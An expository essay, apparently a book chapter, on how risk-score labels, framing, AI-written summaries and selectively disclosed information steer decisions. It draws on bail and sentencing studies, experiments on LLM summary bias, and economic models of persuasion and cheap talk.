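In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) looked for such jumps in about 131,000 Kentucky cases from 2011 to 2013. After an arrest, a court officer added up points for factors such as past failures to appear in court. A total of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. The officer then telephoned a judge and could share the category but not the points. The judge set bail within a few minutes.

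A law that took effect in June 2011 recommended release without money bail for all defendants at low or moderate risk. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk". Under the law, judges granted release without money bail 9.9 percentage points more often to defendants who just qualified as low risk than to those who just missed it. The recommendation was the same for both groups, so the difference reflects the label alone. Before the law, when there was no recommendation, the difference was 7.9 points.

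The label and the recommendation both changed at the boundary between moderate and high. The jump there was 6.5 points before the law and 12.7 points after it. Albright allows for the possibility that some judges did not hear the risk level until the law made it compulsory, and attributes between 4.6 and 6.2 points to the recommendation. In percentage points, changing only the label at the lower boundary had at least as much effect as the recommendation did at the upper one. But the two figures concern different defendants, and the comparison with earlier practice relies on less than three months of data.

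Judges respond reasonably to these labels, since they don't know the points and "moderate" does suggest more risk than "low". The decision to replace 25 possible scores with three words is what steers them. A judge who heard "five points" in one case and "six points" in the next would have little reason to treat the two defendants differently.

The recommendation changed judges' decisions even when it gave them almost no new information. Among people arrested for misdemeanours who had no risk factors, the share released without money bail rose from 66% to about 81%. Albright attributes this increase to protection from blame, since judges could point to the legislature if a defendant they had released committed a crime.

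Albright calls the choice of cut-off for the recommendation "a normative decision". About 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, yet judges had been granting release without money bail in only 32%. A cut-off meant to preserve existing practice would have covered scores below 4 instead of below 14. Either cut-off could be used with the same ranking of defendants, because the ranking doesn't determine how many people should go free.

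Virginia chose the cut-off for its sentencing risk score because it was short of prison beds. In 1994, the state lengthened sentences for violent crime and, to make room, set a goal of diverting a quarter of non-violent offenders from jail or prison. Its sentencing commission later built the risk score and set the cut-off so that the 25% of defendants with the lowest risk fell below it. This quota implied a judgement about how much new crime would justify a year of someone's imprisonment, though nobody had to state it. In 2004, two years after the statewide launch, the cut-off rose by three points, so some defendants who would previously have been above it now counted as low risk.

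In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019), Stevenson and Doleac found that defendants just below Virginia's cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those just above it, and received sentences about 23% shorter. These effects do not come from the score alone, because anyone below the cut-off also had a tick on the cover sheet beside the words "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". Judges could find the exact score on a later page, but it ranked defendants without giving a probability of reoffending.

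The score was weak evidence in any case. In a 2023 appendix to the study, Stevenson and Doleac compared people who were later convicted of another felony with people who were not. In a random pair with one person from each group, the reconvicted person had the higher score 58% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A more complex model they built reached only 59%. The score was therefore weak mainly because reoffending is hard to predict, and a ticked box does not show that uncertainty.

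High scores on Virginia's tool for sex offenders raised the upper limit of the recommended sentence by 50%, 100% or 300%, while low scores left the recommendation unchanged. Defendants just above a cut-off received sentences 34% longer than those just below. Yet after the tool was introduced, average sentences and the share of people going to prison or jail both fell, which its designers did not want. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that low scores gave judges political cover for leniency. Judges can expect public criticism if someone they free reoffends, but few people learn that a prisoner would have been harmless. If this explanation is right, a score can change decisions without recommending the change, by making one choice easier to defend.

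In *Algorithms in Judges' Hands*, Bahl, Topaz and colleagues analysed more than ten thousand court records from before and after Broward County, Florida, adopted a commercial tool called COMPAS. People with low scores were much less likely to be confined than similar people had been before, and people with high scores were much more likely. Confinement fell for both Black and white defendants, but the gap between them widened, because the scores reflected racial inequities in the historical data. The study compares two periods, so it can't rule out the effects of other changes in the county. In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the racial gap widened statewide, although it did grow in the courts that responded most to that state's tool.

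### When officials overrule the score

Judges who had these scores still often ignored them. *Roadblock to Reform*, Stevenson and Doleac's brief for the American Constitution Society, reports that the median Kentucky judge granted the recommended release without money bail to only 37% of low- and moderate-risk defendants. The share of these defendants released before trial rose from 63% to 67%, whereas full compliance would have brought it to 100%. This change was much smaller than the one in bail terms, probably because many defendants had been able to pay their bail anyway.

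The effect also faded. According to The Intercept (2020), the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points soon after Kentucky made risk assessment mandatory, but more than half of that gain had disappeared by 2016. Virginia's judges likewise seemed to use their tool less over time. They diverted fewer than half of the people it recommended for diversion.

Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial work in eight jurisdictions and found that the officers who administer risk assessments, like judges, can override them. A score may therefore already include a human judgement when it reaches a judge.

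A judge who overrides a risk score can be making a value judgement rather than misjudging the risk. Youth is one of the best predictors of reoffending, so young defendants in Virginia tended to have high scores, but judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency. Stevenson and Doleac's appendix compares defendants with the same risk score and recommended sentence, allowing for differences between judges. Their figures imply that young defendants received sentences about 23% shorter than older defendants did, and that Black defendants received sentences about 12% longer than others did. Unrecorded differences between cases may explain part of the second gap, but judges who are free to depart from a score for good reasons can also do so for bad ones.

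This makes it hard to say whether judges should have followed the tools more closely. Virginia's tool had no clear effect on reoffending and left the overall incarceration rate for non-violent offenders unchanged. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that it brought no detectable gain in public safety. But reducing reoffending is only one purpose of a sentence. *Triage Score* (2026), which uses a randomised trial of a bail tool in Utah, sets out a method for comparing the expected utility of decisions made by judges alone, judges with the tool, and the tool alone. Someone using the method has to put a value on each outcome, including an unnecessary detention, so evaluating a risk tool requires the same kind of value judgement as setting its threshold.

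A score can have considerable influence even when people often override it. Imagine a judge who releases 40% of defendants labelled "low risk" without money bail, and 30% of almost identical defendants labelled "moderate". The judge rejects the recommendation in most cases on both sides of the boundary and would probably describe the decisions as independent. Yet for one defendant in ten, the label determines whether release requires money bail. Albright measured a jump of about this size.

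## Summaries, wording and the framing of the same facts

Kentucky's judges heard a single word, such as "moderate", instead of a score. Language models now condense whole documents, such as news articles, product reviews and medical records, into a few sentences, and many readers read only the summary. A summary that recommends nothing belongs to the information stages, but producing it requires choosing which facts to keep and how to word them. Psychologists studied how wording affects choices long before language models existed.

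### The disease problem

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked people to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600 people. They had to choose between a programme with a certain result and a gamble. One group of 152 people read about lives saved, and another group of 155 read about deaths.

| | Certain result | Gamble |
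|---|---|---|
| **Lives saved** | 200 people will be saved (72% chose this) | One-third chance that all 600 will be saved, two-thirds chance that nobody will (28%) |
| **Deaths** | 400 people will die (22%) | One-third chance that nobody will die, two-thirds chance that all 600 will (78%) |

Both rows describe the same two programmes, because if 200 of the 600 people live, 400 die. Changing the wording shifted 50 percentage points of support from the certain result to the gamble. This is a framing effect, in which people choose differently because the same facts are presented with different words, numbers or reference points.

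The finding has held up well in many repeat experiments. Researchers have also found framing effects among financial advisers and hospital leaders who faced risky choices adapted to their own work. *Working memory capacity and the risky-choice framing effect*, which tested 425 North Americans, found no significant link between working memory and susceptibility to framing on the disease problem.

The original 1981 gap was unusually large, though. The meta-analysis in McDonald (2021) pooled 146 experiments on moral judgements, with 49,564 participants. In the experiments where separate groups saw the two wordings, the average effect was 0.50 standard deviations, roughly equivalent to 61% of one group choosing an option and 39% of the other. The 1981 gap was about 1.2 standard deviations. The meta-analysis also found evidence of publication bias (studies with clear effects were more likely to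 be published), so the true average is probably smaller than 0.50.

### Are the two versions equivalent?

Psychologists disagree about whether the two versions of the disease problem give people the same information. "200 people will be saved" leaves out what happens to the other 400. A reader could take it to mean that at least 200 will live, and "400 people will die" to mean that at least 400 will die. On those readings the certain programme is better in the first version than in the second, so it makes sense to choose it only in the first.

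Researchers can test this explanation by completing the descriptions, for example "200 people will be saved and 400 will not". *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Persist When Option Descriptions are Matched and Complete* reports that the framing effect survives this change. But the effect's size and direction depend on how complete the descriptions are and whether they match, so missing information seems to explain part of the usual result.

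A speaker's wording can also reveal what the speaker knows or thinks. Someone who calls a glass half empty has often seen somebody drink from it. A surgeon who tells a patient that 90% of people survive an operation probably has a higher opinion of it than one who says that 10% die. Psychologists call this information leakage. Because of it, a patient can reasonably react differently to two logically equivalent sentences, though the wording still steers the patient by hinting at what to do.

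Following that hint makes sense only if the speaker has an informed opinion. The surgeon's optimism may come from years of operating, but a language model may write "90% survive" because its source did, because the patient asked about survival, or because a hospital instructed it to be reassuring. Patients who take the phrase as an expert's judgment could easily be mistaken.

When a fact is only reworded, readers can still recover the other version, since anyone who knows that 90% survive can work out that 10% die. In a broad review of research on framing in language, Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) conclude that framing is powerful but not inevitable, because people can always reframe an issue for themselves. Reframing is harder when a text shifts the emphasis, for example by giving a paragraph to the survivors and half a sentence to the complications. When the text omits the complications,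 readers lack the information they need to reframe the issue. Summaries nearly always shift emphasis and omit things, because they have to be shorter than their sources.

### One report, two accurate summaries

Suppose a town's bridge manager receives this report from an inspector:

> The deck and 12 of the 14 steel cables are sound. The other two cables have corrosion 2 mm deep, up from 1 mm in 2023. The bridge would stand if any one cable failed. It is probably safe for another year, but I could not examine the cable anchors, which are inside the concrete. Repairs would cost £40,000 and close the bridge for three weeks.

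One accurate summary is:

> The deck and 12 of the 14 cables are sound, and the bridge would stand even if a cable failed. It is probably safe for another year. Repairs would cost £40,000 and close it for three weeks.

Another is:

> Corrosion in two cables has doubled in depth since 2023. The inspector could not examine the cable anchors and is not certain that the bridge is safe for another year.

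A manager would probably wait after reading only the first summary and order repairs after reading only the second, though neither summary contains a false statement or a recommendation.

The two summaries differ mostly in what they leave out. The first omits the worsening corrosion and the hidden anchors, and the second omits the spare strength and the cost. Order matters too, as it does in search results, and the first summary opens with good news. Wording changes the tone even where the facts are identical. "Doubled" sounds worse than "up from 1 mm", and "12 of the 14 cables are sound" sounds better than "two cables have corrosion". "Probably safe" and "not certain that the bridge is safe" both fairly describe the inspector's doubt, but "probably safe" directs attention to the likely outcome and the other phrase to the chance that the bridge is unsafe.

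The manager could get either summary, depending on the question. "Can the repairs wait until next year?" would tend to produce the first, and "What is wrong with the bridge?" the second. Both would be reasonable answers, so the manager might not realise that the question had determined which facts the AI included.

This manager could simply read the five sentences, but few people would check a summary against a 200-page case file.

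### How often summaries change tone or emphasis

In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) had language models summarise product reviews and news interviews. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, classed each source and each summary as positive, negative or neutral. On average, 26.42% of summaries were classed differently from their source. By a separate measure, 10.12% of summaries reflected the beginning of the source noticeably more than the middle.

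Most of the changes were mild. In an earlier version of the article, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, which breaks down the results for four of the models, most shifts were to or from neutral. Reversals between positive and negative occurred in 1.6% to 4.0% of the review summaries, depending on the model, and in less than 1% of the interview summaries.

Some of the apparent changes are probably measurement error. In replies to peer reviewers, Alessa and colleagues report that GPT-4o-mini's labels matched customers' star ratings for 92% of 500 reviews. If its errors on a review and its summary were independent, the two labels would disagree about 15% of the time (2 × 0.92 × 0.08) even when the summary was faithful. The true figure is lower, because the two texts are so similar that the errors surely overlap. But three of the models had measured rates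 of change of only 14.5% to 16% on product reviews, so part of that could be noise.

A summary can receive a different sentiment label from the original text without distorting it. One customer praised a tablet's apps and price, complained about its storage, and ended by saying they were returning it. GPT-4o-mini classed the review as neutral and the summary as negative. The summary arguably captured the customer's verdict better than the review's neutral label did.

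The models in the study are small or old by the standards of late 2026, but the newer ones did not do better. Gemma 3, with 27 billion parameters, changed the class of 26.5% of reviews and 41.9% of interviews, compared with 16.0% and 24.8% for the much older GPT-3.5-turbo.

One peer reviewer objected that the study has no human summaries for comparison. Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) provide such a comparison for news in *Frame In, Frame Out*. They took 15,499 one-sentence summaries that 27 systems wrote of BBC articles, and had three language models vote on whether each summary put an interpretation on events. They then adjusted the resulting rates using expert labels for 320 of the summaries.

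Human writers framed about 53% of political stories and 31% of stories on health and science, and many of the larger models exceeded those rates. In one example, a human summary reported a study's finding that South African burgers and sausages contained donkey, water buffalo and goat meat, while a system's summary described a "growing scandal". The rates are rough because the adjustment gives every summary a value of either 0.778 or 0.163, so no system could score above 77.8% or below 16.3%. But the comparison shows that human summaries are often far from neutral.

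Summaries can also reduce slant. Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, examined 41,331 summaries that the AI tools in three web browsers wrote of American news articles. On average, the article supported 82.8% of a summary's sentences and contradicted 2.5%. It neither supported nor contradicted the rest, often because the tool had worded something loosely or added background.

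The tools produced more neutral summaries for about 31% of the ideologically slanted articles and kept about 95% of the neutral articles neutral. They toned down the anger in 56.1% of the angry articles and added anger to only 2.3% of the others. The effect on fear was less one-sided. They reduced it in 21.2% of the fearful articles and added it to 11.7% of the others. Someone who reads these summaries instead of the articles will usually get a calmer account.

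But softening an article also changes its emphasis, and the tools softened some kinds of article more than others. The summaries were more neutral than the originals for 41.2% of articles favourable to Republicans, but for only 22.6% of unfavourable ones. For Democrats the figures were 34.9% and 33.3%. Xia and colleagues suggest that the gap may come from how journalists express these views, rather than from a bias in the tools. Either way, readers of the summaries would miss more of the praise for Republicans than of the criticism. The study measured only the texts, so it can't show whether this affects readers' opinions.

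A model that summarises many documents also has to weigh them against each other. In *AI Summaries Overrepresent Fake Reviews*, Zhai and Ching (2026) argue that Amazon's AI summaries give fake reviews too much weight. The software looks for themes that many reviews share, and fake reviews resemble one another more than real ones do. Sellers who manipulated reviews received more positive summaries than other sellers with similar ratings, and their sales ranks improved more after the summaries appeared. A summary can therefore mislead customers about a product even when it accurately reports what reviewers mention most often.

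Quan reports in *Soft Deception by Design* that AI summaries of hotel reviews were more positive than the reviews themselves, by an average of 0.23 on the study's scale. The gap was largest for hotels with low ratings or few reviews, which are the ones customers most need to be warned about.

### When the summary gets the tone wrong

Alessa and colleagues also tested whether a change of tone affects what people buy. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, they recruited 70 people to read either original reviews of products such as headsets and radios or AI summaries of those reviews. The researchers chose summaries that had turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one.

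People said they would buy the product in 84% of cases after reading the summary and 52% after reading the original. They were also willing to pay 4.5% more. The published abstract describes people as 32% more likely to buy, but 32 is the difference in percentage points. The relative increase is 62%.

This is strong evidence that an inaccurate summary can change a decision, but it does not show the effect of a typical summary. In the earlier version's breakdown, only about 4% of review summaries made a neutral or negative review positive. If each of those had the full effect and the others had none, using summaries would raise purchases by about 1.3 percentage points overall (0.04 × 32). Shifts from positive to neutral were more common, at 6% to 21% depending on the model, and might reduce purchases. The average effect could therefore be close to zero or negative, though individual customers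 could still buy a poor headset because its summary was wrong.

Readers can correct a misleading summary if they also read the source. In *First Impressions*, the shopping experiment on the order of summaries and reviews, the researchers reversed the judgements in Amazon's real summaries by hand, so that "easy to set up" became "hard to set up". Participants' ratings moved towards the summary by an average of 0.64 points on a five-point scale. Negative summaries had more influence than positive ones.

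When the summary and the reviews conflicted, however, the reviews had more influence. Only 22.5% of attitude ratings stayed the same after people read reviews that conflicted with the summary, compared with 46.2% after they read a summary that conflicted with the reviews. But every participant saw four short reviews. Shoppers who rely on a summary because a product has 3,000 reviews are less likely to find the ones that contradict it.

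### When the summary is faithful

Neither of those experiments can show what happens when a summary is faithful to its source but one-sided. Xu, Dash and colleagues tested this with 2,004 American adults in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025). Each participant saw a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. The page always had 12 results in random order, four emphasising benefits, four emphasising harms and four neutral.

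A control group of about 400 people saw only the results. The others also saw a 100-word AI summary at the top or in the middle of the page. The researchers had instructed GPT-4o to write each summary from the results alone and to emphasise either only the benefits or only the harms. Nobody who saw a summary had more facts than the control group. Some of the material contained false claims, which the researchers explained to participants afterwards, but the control group saw the same results.

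The table shows how far each type of summary moved people's views on six-point scales, compared with people who saw no summary. A positive number means a more favourable view.

| | Benefits summary | Harms summary |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the product or practice | +0.38 | −0.40 |
| Intention to use it | +0.15 (not significant) | −0.35 |
| Policy views | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.34 |

People who read about benefits and people who read about harms ended up about 0.8 points apart in attitude, although they had seen the same 12 results, so the summaries steered them without adding new information. Xu and colleagues preregistered the experiment and tested each outcome by combining the two types of summary. All three combined tests were significant. The effects on intentions and policy came mainly from the harms summaries, but these effects were not significantly stronger than those of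 the benefits summaries.

Putting the summary at the top of the page slightly strengthened its effect on attitudes but had no significant effect on intentions or policy views. Benefits summaries were more persuasive for people who knew little about the topic, and people who trusted AI more were more susceptible on several measures. The groups spent similar amounts of time on the page, so the summaries did not work simply by making people read longer.

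The experiment can't show how much of this influence came from the AI label. The summary repeated only one side's arguments, and the same text might have been just as persuasive without a label or under a journalist's name. Participants also couldn't click on the results or choose their own search terms. They gave their opinions immediately afterwards, so the effect may fade.

The experiment may understate the effect in one respect, because every participant had the balanced results on the same page as the summary. Someone who reads only the summary doesn't see the other side. A person who asks "What are the benefits of raw milk?" has in effect given the same instruction as the researchers, to summarise only one side, and may mistake the answer for an overview of the evidence.

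### Summaries that help people think

Summaries can also improve decisions. Quan and Chin (2026), in *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty*, asked people to choose between two options whose details were hidden. Participants uncovered one piece of information at a time and decided when to stop. Some could record notes in an assistant based on GPT-4o-mini and request a summary. The assistant gave either a gist summary, which stated the main point of the comparison, or a verbatim summary, which kept the details. After each summary, it prompted participants to say what mattered to them or what they still needed to know.

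In two experiments with 54 participants each, people chose more accurately and felt more confident with the assistant than without it, especially when they couldn't predict how useful the next piece of information would be. People who received the gist combined the evidence more efficiently and seemed less inclined to search for too long, though the difference in searching was only descriptive. Those who received the verbatim version explored more.

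These summaries condensed only what participants had chosen to write down, so the participants decided which facts mattered. That removes much of the risk of omission that arises when a model reads a case file for someone, but it also means the gains may not carry over to such cases. The study can't separate the effect of the summaries from the effects of taking notes and answering the assistant's questions, either of which might help people think more clearly.

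Even in this favourable arrangement, seeing the gist made people more likely to stop looking at evidence, while seeing the details made them more likely to continue. A designer who chose between the two formats would therefore partly be choosing how much evidence people saw before deciding.

Doctors may need quite different kinds of information from the same system. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) studied decisions about fluids and drugs for patients with sepsis. They treat an AI system as a collection of separate pieces of information, each of which can affect reasoning in its own way. They object to the usual picture of decision support, in which a machine gives advice and a person accepts or rejects it.

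Researchers designed eight pieces of information for physicians, including unusual features of the case, what other doctors had done and a recommended plan. They observed and interviewed six intensive-care teams, then asked 25 physicians to think aloud while using different combinations on difficult cases. Besides making the physicians accept or reject a plan, the information influenced them in several other ways, such as helping them resolve contradictions in a case or leading them to consider alternatives.

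In medicine too, the user's question can shape the answer. In one prototype, the doctor selects a treatment plan, and the system displays the patient's risk of needing a second-line drug under that plan and how often similar patients received that plan. The doctor does not see the risk for plans they never select. The system can also influence the doctor without recommending anything. A doctor who learns that few similar patients received the chosen plan may well reconsider it, although the figure describes only what others did.

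Thinking aloud reveals only the influences that people notice, and the experiments on search rankings and reviews suggest that they miss many. The study therefore can't establish how many treatment decisions the information changed, or whether it would have helped patients. The clinicians did value the information when it fitted their current goals and added to what they already knew. Clinicians often complain that conventional tools, by contrast, flag problems they have already spotted.

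Sepsis guidelines leave much open, and good doctors can disagree about whether to give more fluid or start a drug earlier. Sivaraman and colleagues conclude that AI information should focus on tasks like this, where decisions vary and doctors have the most discretion. These are the cases where doctors most want help, and where a different selection of true facts is most likely to change the treatment.

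## How far information alone can move a rational decision-maker

Many of the effects described so far look like failures of human reasoning. A perfect reasoner would make the same choice in both versions of the disease problem, if the two really are equivalent, and would not favour a candidate because of the order of search results. Perhaps steering would disappear if people reasoned better.

Economists study the influence of information with models of a sender, who controls the information, and a receiver, who makes the decision. The receiver usually updates their beliefs by Bayes's rule, which gives the correct probability of a claim after new evidence, and then chooses whatever best serves their own aims. This is a demanding standard of rationality, yet the sender can often change what the receiver does.

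### The prosecutor and the judge

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the best-known example. A prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible. A judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and considers the two mistakes equally bad, so the judge convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50%. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty.

The prosecutor must report the results of the investigation honestly, but chooses whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to run and what to ask an expert witness. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that always incriminates a guilty defendant and incriminates an innocent one with probability 3/7. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge knows how the investigation works and correctly calculates that an incriminated defendant has a 50%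 chance of being guilty, which is just enough to convict.

| Investigation, for 100 defendants | Guilty people convicted | Innocent people convicted | Total convictions | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Reveals the whole truth | 30 | 0 | 30 | 100 |
| Best for the prosecutor | 30 | 30 | 60 | 70 |

The defendants are the same in every row, so the choice of investigation changes the verdicts, even though the judge makes no reasoning errors and knows exactly what the prosecutor is trying to do. The judge is right 70% of the time with or without the prosecutor's investigation, so only the prosecutor benefits from the information.

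The judge is no worse off than with no investigation, because a rational person can always ignore information that doesn't help. Kamenica and Gentzkow conclude that if persuasion systematically harms people in practice, those people are probably not fully rational. But this is a low standard, since the judge still convicts 30 innocent people whom a judge who knew the whole truth would acquit.

### The most a sender can achieve

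The prosecutor's method works because the judge can only convict or acquit, and 50% confidence in guilt is enough to convict. Full proof would make the judge 100% sure, which is more than the prosecutor needs. The prosecutor therefore designs an investigation that incriminates some innocent defendants along with the guilty, so that the judge is only 50% sure but still convicts.

The same reasoning gives a general limit. Suppose the receiver starts with a probability *p* that a claim is true, and takes the action the sender wants only if that probability reaches a threshold *t*, which is higher than *p*. Let *q* be how often the receiver takes the action. The claim must be true in at least a share *t* of those cases, so cases in which the claim is true and the receiver acts make up at least *t* × *q* of the total. They cannot make up more than *p*, because the claim is true only that often.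 Therefore:

*q* ≤ *p* / *t*

The sender reaches this limit by always giving the favourable signal when the claim is true and giving it with probability *p*(1 − *t*) / (*t*(1 − *p*)) when the claim is false. With *p* = 0.3 and *t* = 0.5, that probability is 3/7 and the limit is 60%.

The sender has less influence when the receiver requires more certainty before acting. If the judge required 90% certainty to convict, the prosecutor could obtain at most 33 convictions per 100 defendants, only three more than if the judge knew who was guilty. The sender has much more influence when the threshold is low, as it is when missing a case would be far worse than a false alarm. Suppose 5% of calls to a child-protection hotline concern a child in danger, and a worker investigates whenever the risk is at least 10%. With perfect information, the worker would investigate 5% of calls. Someone who wanted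 as many investigations as possible could design an information system that led a fully rational worker to investigate 50%.

Steering of this kind also depends on how the receiver's beliefs affect their actions. Before seeing any evidence, a rational person must expect their belief to stay the same on average, since otherwise they should change it now. If a judge awarded damages of £1 million multiplied by the probability of fault, and that probability started at 30%, the average award would be £300,000 however the case was investigated. The sender gains when the decision has a cut-off, such as whether to convict, hire or operate.

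In the basic model, where the receiver is perfectly rational and has no other evidence, a system that is not allowed to recommend anything loses no influence. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender can replace any set of signals with recommendations, such as "convict" and "acquit", and the receiver will follow them and make the same decisions as before. If recommendations have more influence than flags carrying the same information, as they did in the hotline experiment, the difference must come from something outside this model, such as trust, a wish to avoid blame, or other evidence that people can compare with a description.

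### What the limit assumes

The most important assumption is commitment, which means that the prosecutor fixes the investigation in advance, the judge knows how it works, and the prosecutor reports the result even if it is unwelcome. Some real arrangements come close. American prosecutors must disclose important evidence that favours the defendant, medical researchers register trials before enrolling patients, and a rating agency may score every hospital by the same procedure. But Wolitzky (2024) notes in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course that the assumption is often inappropriate.

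Software that applies one fixed rule to every case arguably fits the assumption better than most human advocates, who can change tactics after seeing the facts. However, users often don't know the rule. A judge who did not know that the investigation incriminates three in seven innocent people could not work out what an incriminating result meant, and might take it for much stronger evidence than it is.

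Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the sender gains at least as much with commitment as with any other form of communication, so *p*/*t* remains the limit for a rational receiver even when the sender is free to bluff. The model also assumes that both sides start with the same beliefs and that the sender's message cannot change the facts, so it does not cover forecasts that alter what they predict.

A sender with a strong interest in the outcome may still do best by telling the whole truth. In another of Kamenica and Gentzkow's examples, a lobbyist funds a study for a politician who is choosing a level of regulation. The lobbyist's ideal level depends partly on what is best for society and partly on a fixed industry goal. The lobbyist does best to fund a study that reveals everything if what is best for society has more than half the weight, and to fund no study if it has less. A slanted study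 is never the best choice, because the politician can set any level and a rational politician would allow for the slant. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that if slanted studies do benefit their funders, the audience may not be fully rational, although the funders might also have different aims or be unable to commit to honest reporting.

### Showing only the favourable evidence

A sender who already has the evidence may be able to choose what to pass on. Suppose ten genuine reports bear on whether a drug works, five favourable and five unfavourable. Each favourable report doubles the odds that the drug works, and each unfavourable one halves them. A doctor who starts at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, and reads all ten ends up back at 50%. If the manufacturer shows the doctor only four favourable reports, and the doctor takes them as a fair sample, the odds rise to 2⁴, or 16 to 1, which is a probability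 of about 94%.

A more sceptical doctor knows that ten reports exist and that the manufacturer wants to sell the drug. The manufacturer would presumably have shown any favourable report, so the doctor counts the six missing ones as unfavourable. The odds become 2⁴ / 2⁶, or 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. The manufacturer would do better to show all five favourable reports, because the doctor would then count the other five as unfavourable and arrive at 50%, the same as if the manufacturer had shown all ten.

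A manufacturer with ten favourable reports will show all ten to avoid looking like one with nine. One with nine can't pass for one with ten, so it shows all nine to avoid looking like one with eight, and so on. Economists call this unravelling. Grossman (1981) and Milgrom (1981) developed the idea for senders who can withhold information but cannot lie. In Milgrom's paper, *Good News and Bad News*, buyers conclude that any product information a salesman withholds is unfavourable.

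This protection depends on the receiver knowing what the sender could have shown. Suppose a drug has a 50% chance of working, and a search for evidence produces a decisive report only half the time. The manufacturer publishes good reports and hides bad ones. In 100 such cases, 50 searches find nothing, and half of those 50 drugs work. Another 25 searches find a bad report, which the manufacturer hides. A doctor who sees no report should therefore put the drug's chance of working at 25 in 75, or one in three. That is lower than 50%, but a hidden report would have lowered it to zero, and the doctor can't tell whether the manufacturer hid a report or found nothing. People who read an AI summary are often in this doctor's position, since they seldom know how many documents the software found or what it left out.

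The receiver must also know which way the sender is biased. In Onuchic's *Advisors with Hidden Motives* (2022), a seller knows how profitable each object is and the buyer does not. The seller steers sales towards the more profitable objects by choosing what to disclose. Making the profits public can leave the buyer worse off, because a seller that can no longer steer sales may have no reason to disclose anything.

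Software may drop a report without any motive, because of the report's length, format or place in the file. If those features are unrelated to what the report concludes, four favourable reports are a fair sample, and 94% is a sensible response to them. The danger is a filter that tends to drop one side's reports for a reason the reader doesn't know about, since suspicion of the sender's motives won't reveal this bias.

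Finally, people have to infer that withheld information is unfavourable, and many don't. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a simple laboratory game. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers were not suspicious enough about what they hadn't seen unless they received repeated feedback. Senders had accurate beliefs, on average, about how receivers would act, and withheld information accordingly. Selective disclosure therefore works partly through human error, but the hidden search result would mislead even a perfect reasoner.

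### When the receiver can't verify anything

A sender who can say anything without penalty, which economists call cheap talk, has less influence over a rational receiver than one who can prove a claim. If the prosecutor merely asserted that a defendant was guilty, the judge would learn nothing, because the prosecutor would say the same about every defendant. The judge would then convict nobody, compared with 60 defendants in 100 when the prosecutor commits to an investigation.

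Cheap talk can be informative when the two sides' interests partly agree. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that the sender then reports only a range in which the truth lies, and that communication becomes more informative as the two sides' preferences become more similar. (Their original proof contained some errors, which Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected without changing the result.)

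Suppose an adviser knows the right budget for a project, which is equally likely to be any amount from zero to £100 million. The manager wants to spend the right amount, while the adviser always wants £10 million more. If the manager believed exact figures, the adviser would add £10 million to them, so the manager can't trust them. But the manager can believe "under £30 million" or "over £30 million", and spend the middle of the range, £15 million or £65 million. If the right amount is £29 million, the adviser would like £39 million, which is closer to £15 million than to £65 million, so the adviser does better by telling the truth. At exactly £30 million, the two answers are equally good for the adviser.

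By the formula in Wolitzky's lecture, an adviser who wants only £1 million extra could credibly distinguish up to seven ranges, while one who wants £25 million extra or more could not credibly say anything. Conflicting interests therefore limit how far an adviser can mislead a rational decision-maker, but they also prevent them from communicating some information that both would like to share.

More options can make even a self-interested sender believable. Wolitzky describes a seller who wants to sell either of two products and doesn't care which. The buyer will take at most one and might prefer to buy nothing. If the seller says which product is better for the buyer, the chance of a sale rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and both sides gain. The seller has no reason to lie about which is better unless one product pays a higher commission.

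In *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, Lipnowski and Ravid (2020) found that a sender with a known favourite can gain credibility by making its most self-serving message less informative. In their example, one of two reforms is good, and each is equally likely to be the good one. A lawmaker will pass a reform only if at least 75% sure that it is good, so without advice the lawmaker passes neither. A think tank knows which reform is good, and it likes the second reform best and the current law least.

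The think tank always recommends the second reform when that reform is good, and also recommends it a third of the time when the first is good. After hearing "pass the second", the lawmaker is 75% sure that the second reform is good and passes it half the time. The first reform passes whenever the think tank recommends it. Both messages are equally good for the think tank on average, so it has no reason to depart from this pattern. Each reform passes one-third of the time, although neither would have passed without advice. If the think tank could commit to the same rule, the lawmaker would pass the second reform every time it was recommended, which is two-thirds of the time. Wolitzky cautions that results of this kind may be fragile, because they require a sender who is exactly indifferent between messages to choose them in the right proportions.

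### Rivals and independent evidence

A second informant with opposite interests can undo the effect of selective disclosure, even if the reader isn't sceptical. If the manufacturer shows the doctor the five favourable drug reports and a competitor shows the five unfavourable ones, a trusting doctor ends up at 50%.

Competition between informants can also keep them honest when the receiver can't verify what they say. Wolitzky gives an example in which one action is bad for every informant. The receiver takes that action whenever the informants disagree, so each of them does best to tell the truth as long as the others do. Wolitzky notes that such an action may not exist. Competition also doesn't guarantee better information, because two informants with the same interest may leave out the same facts.

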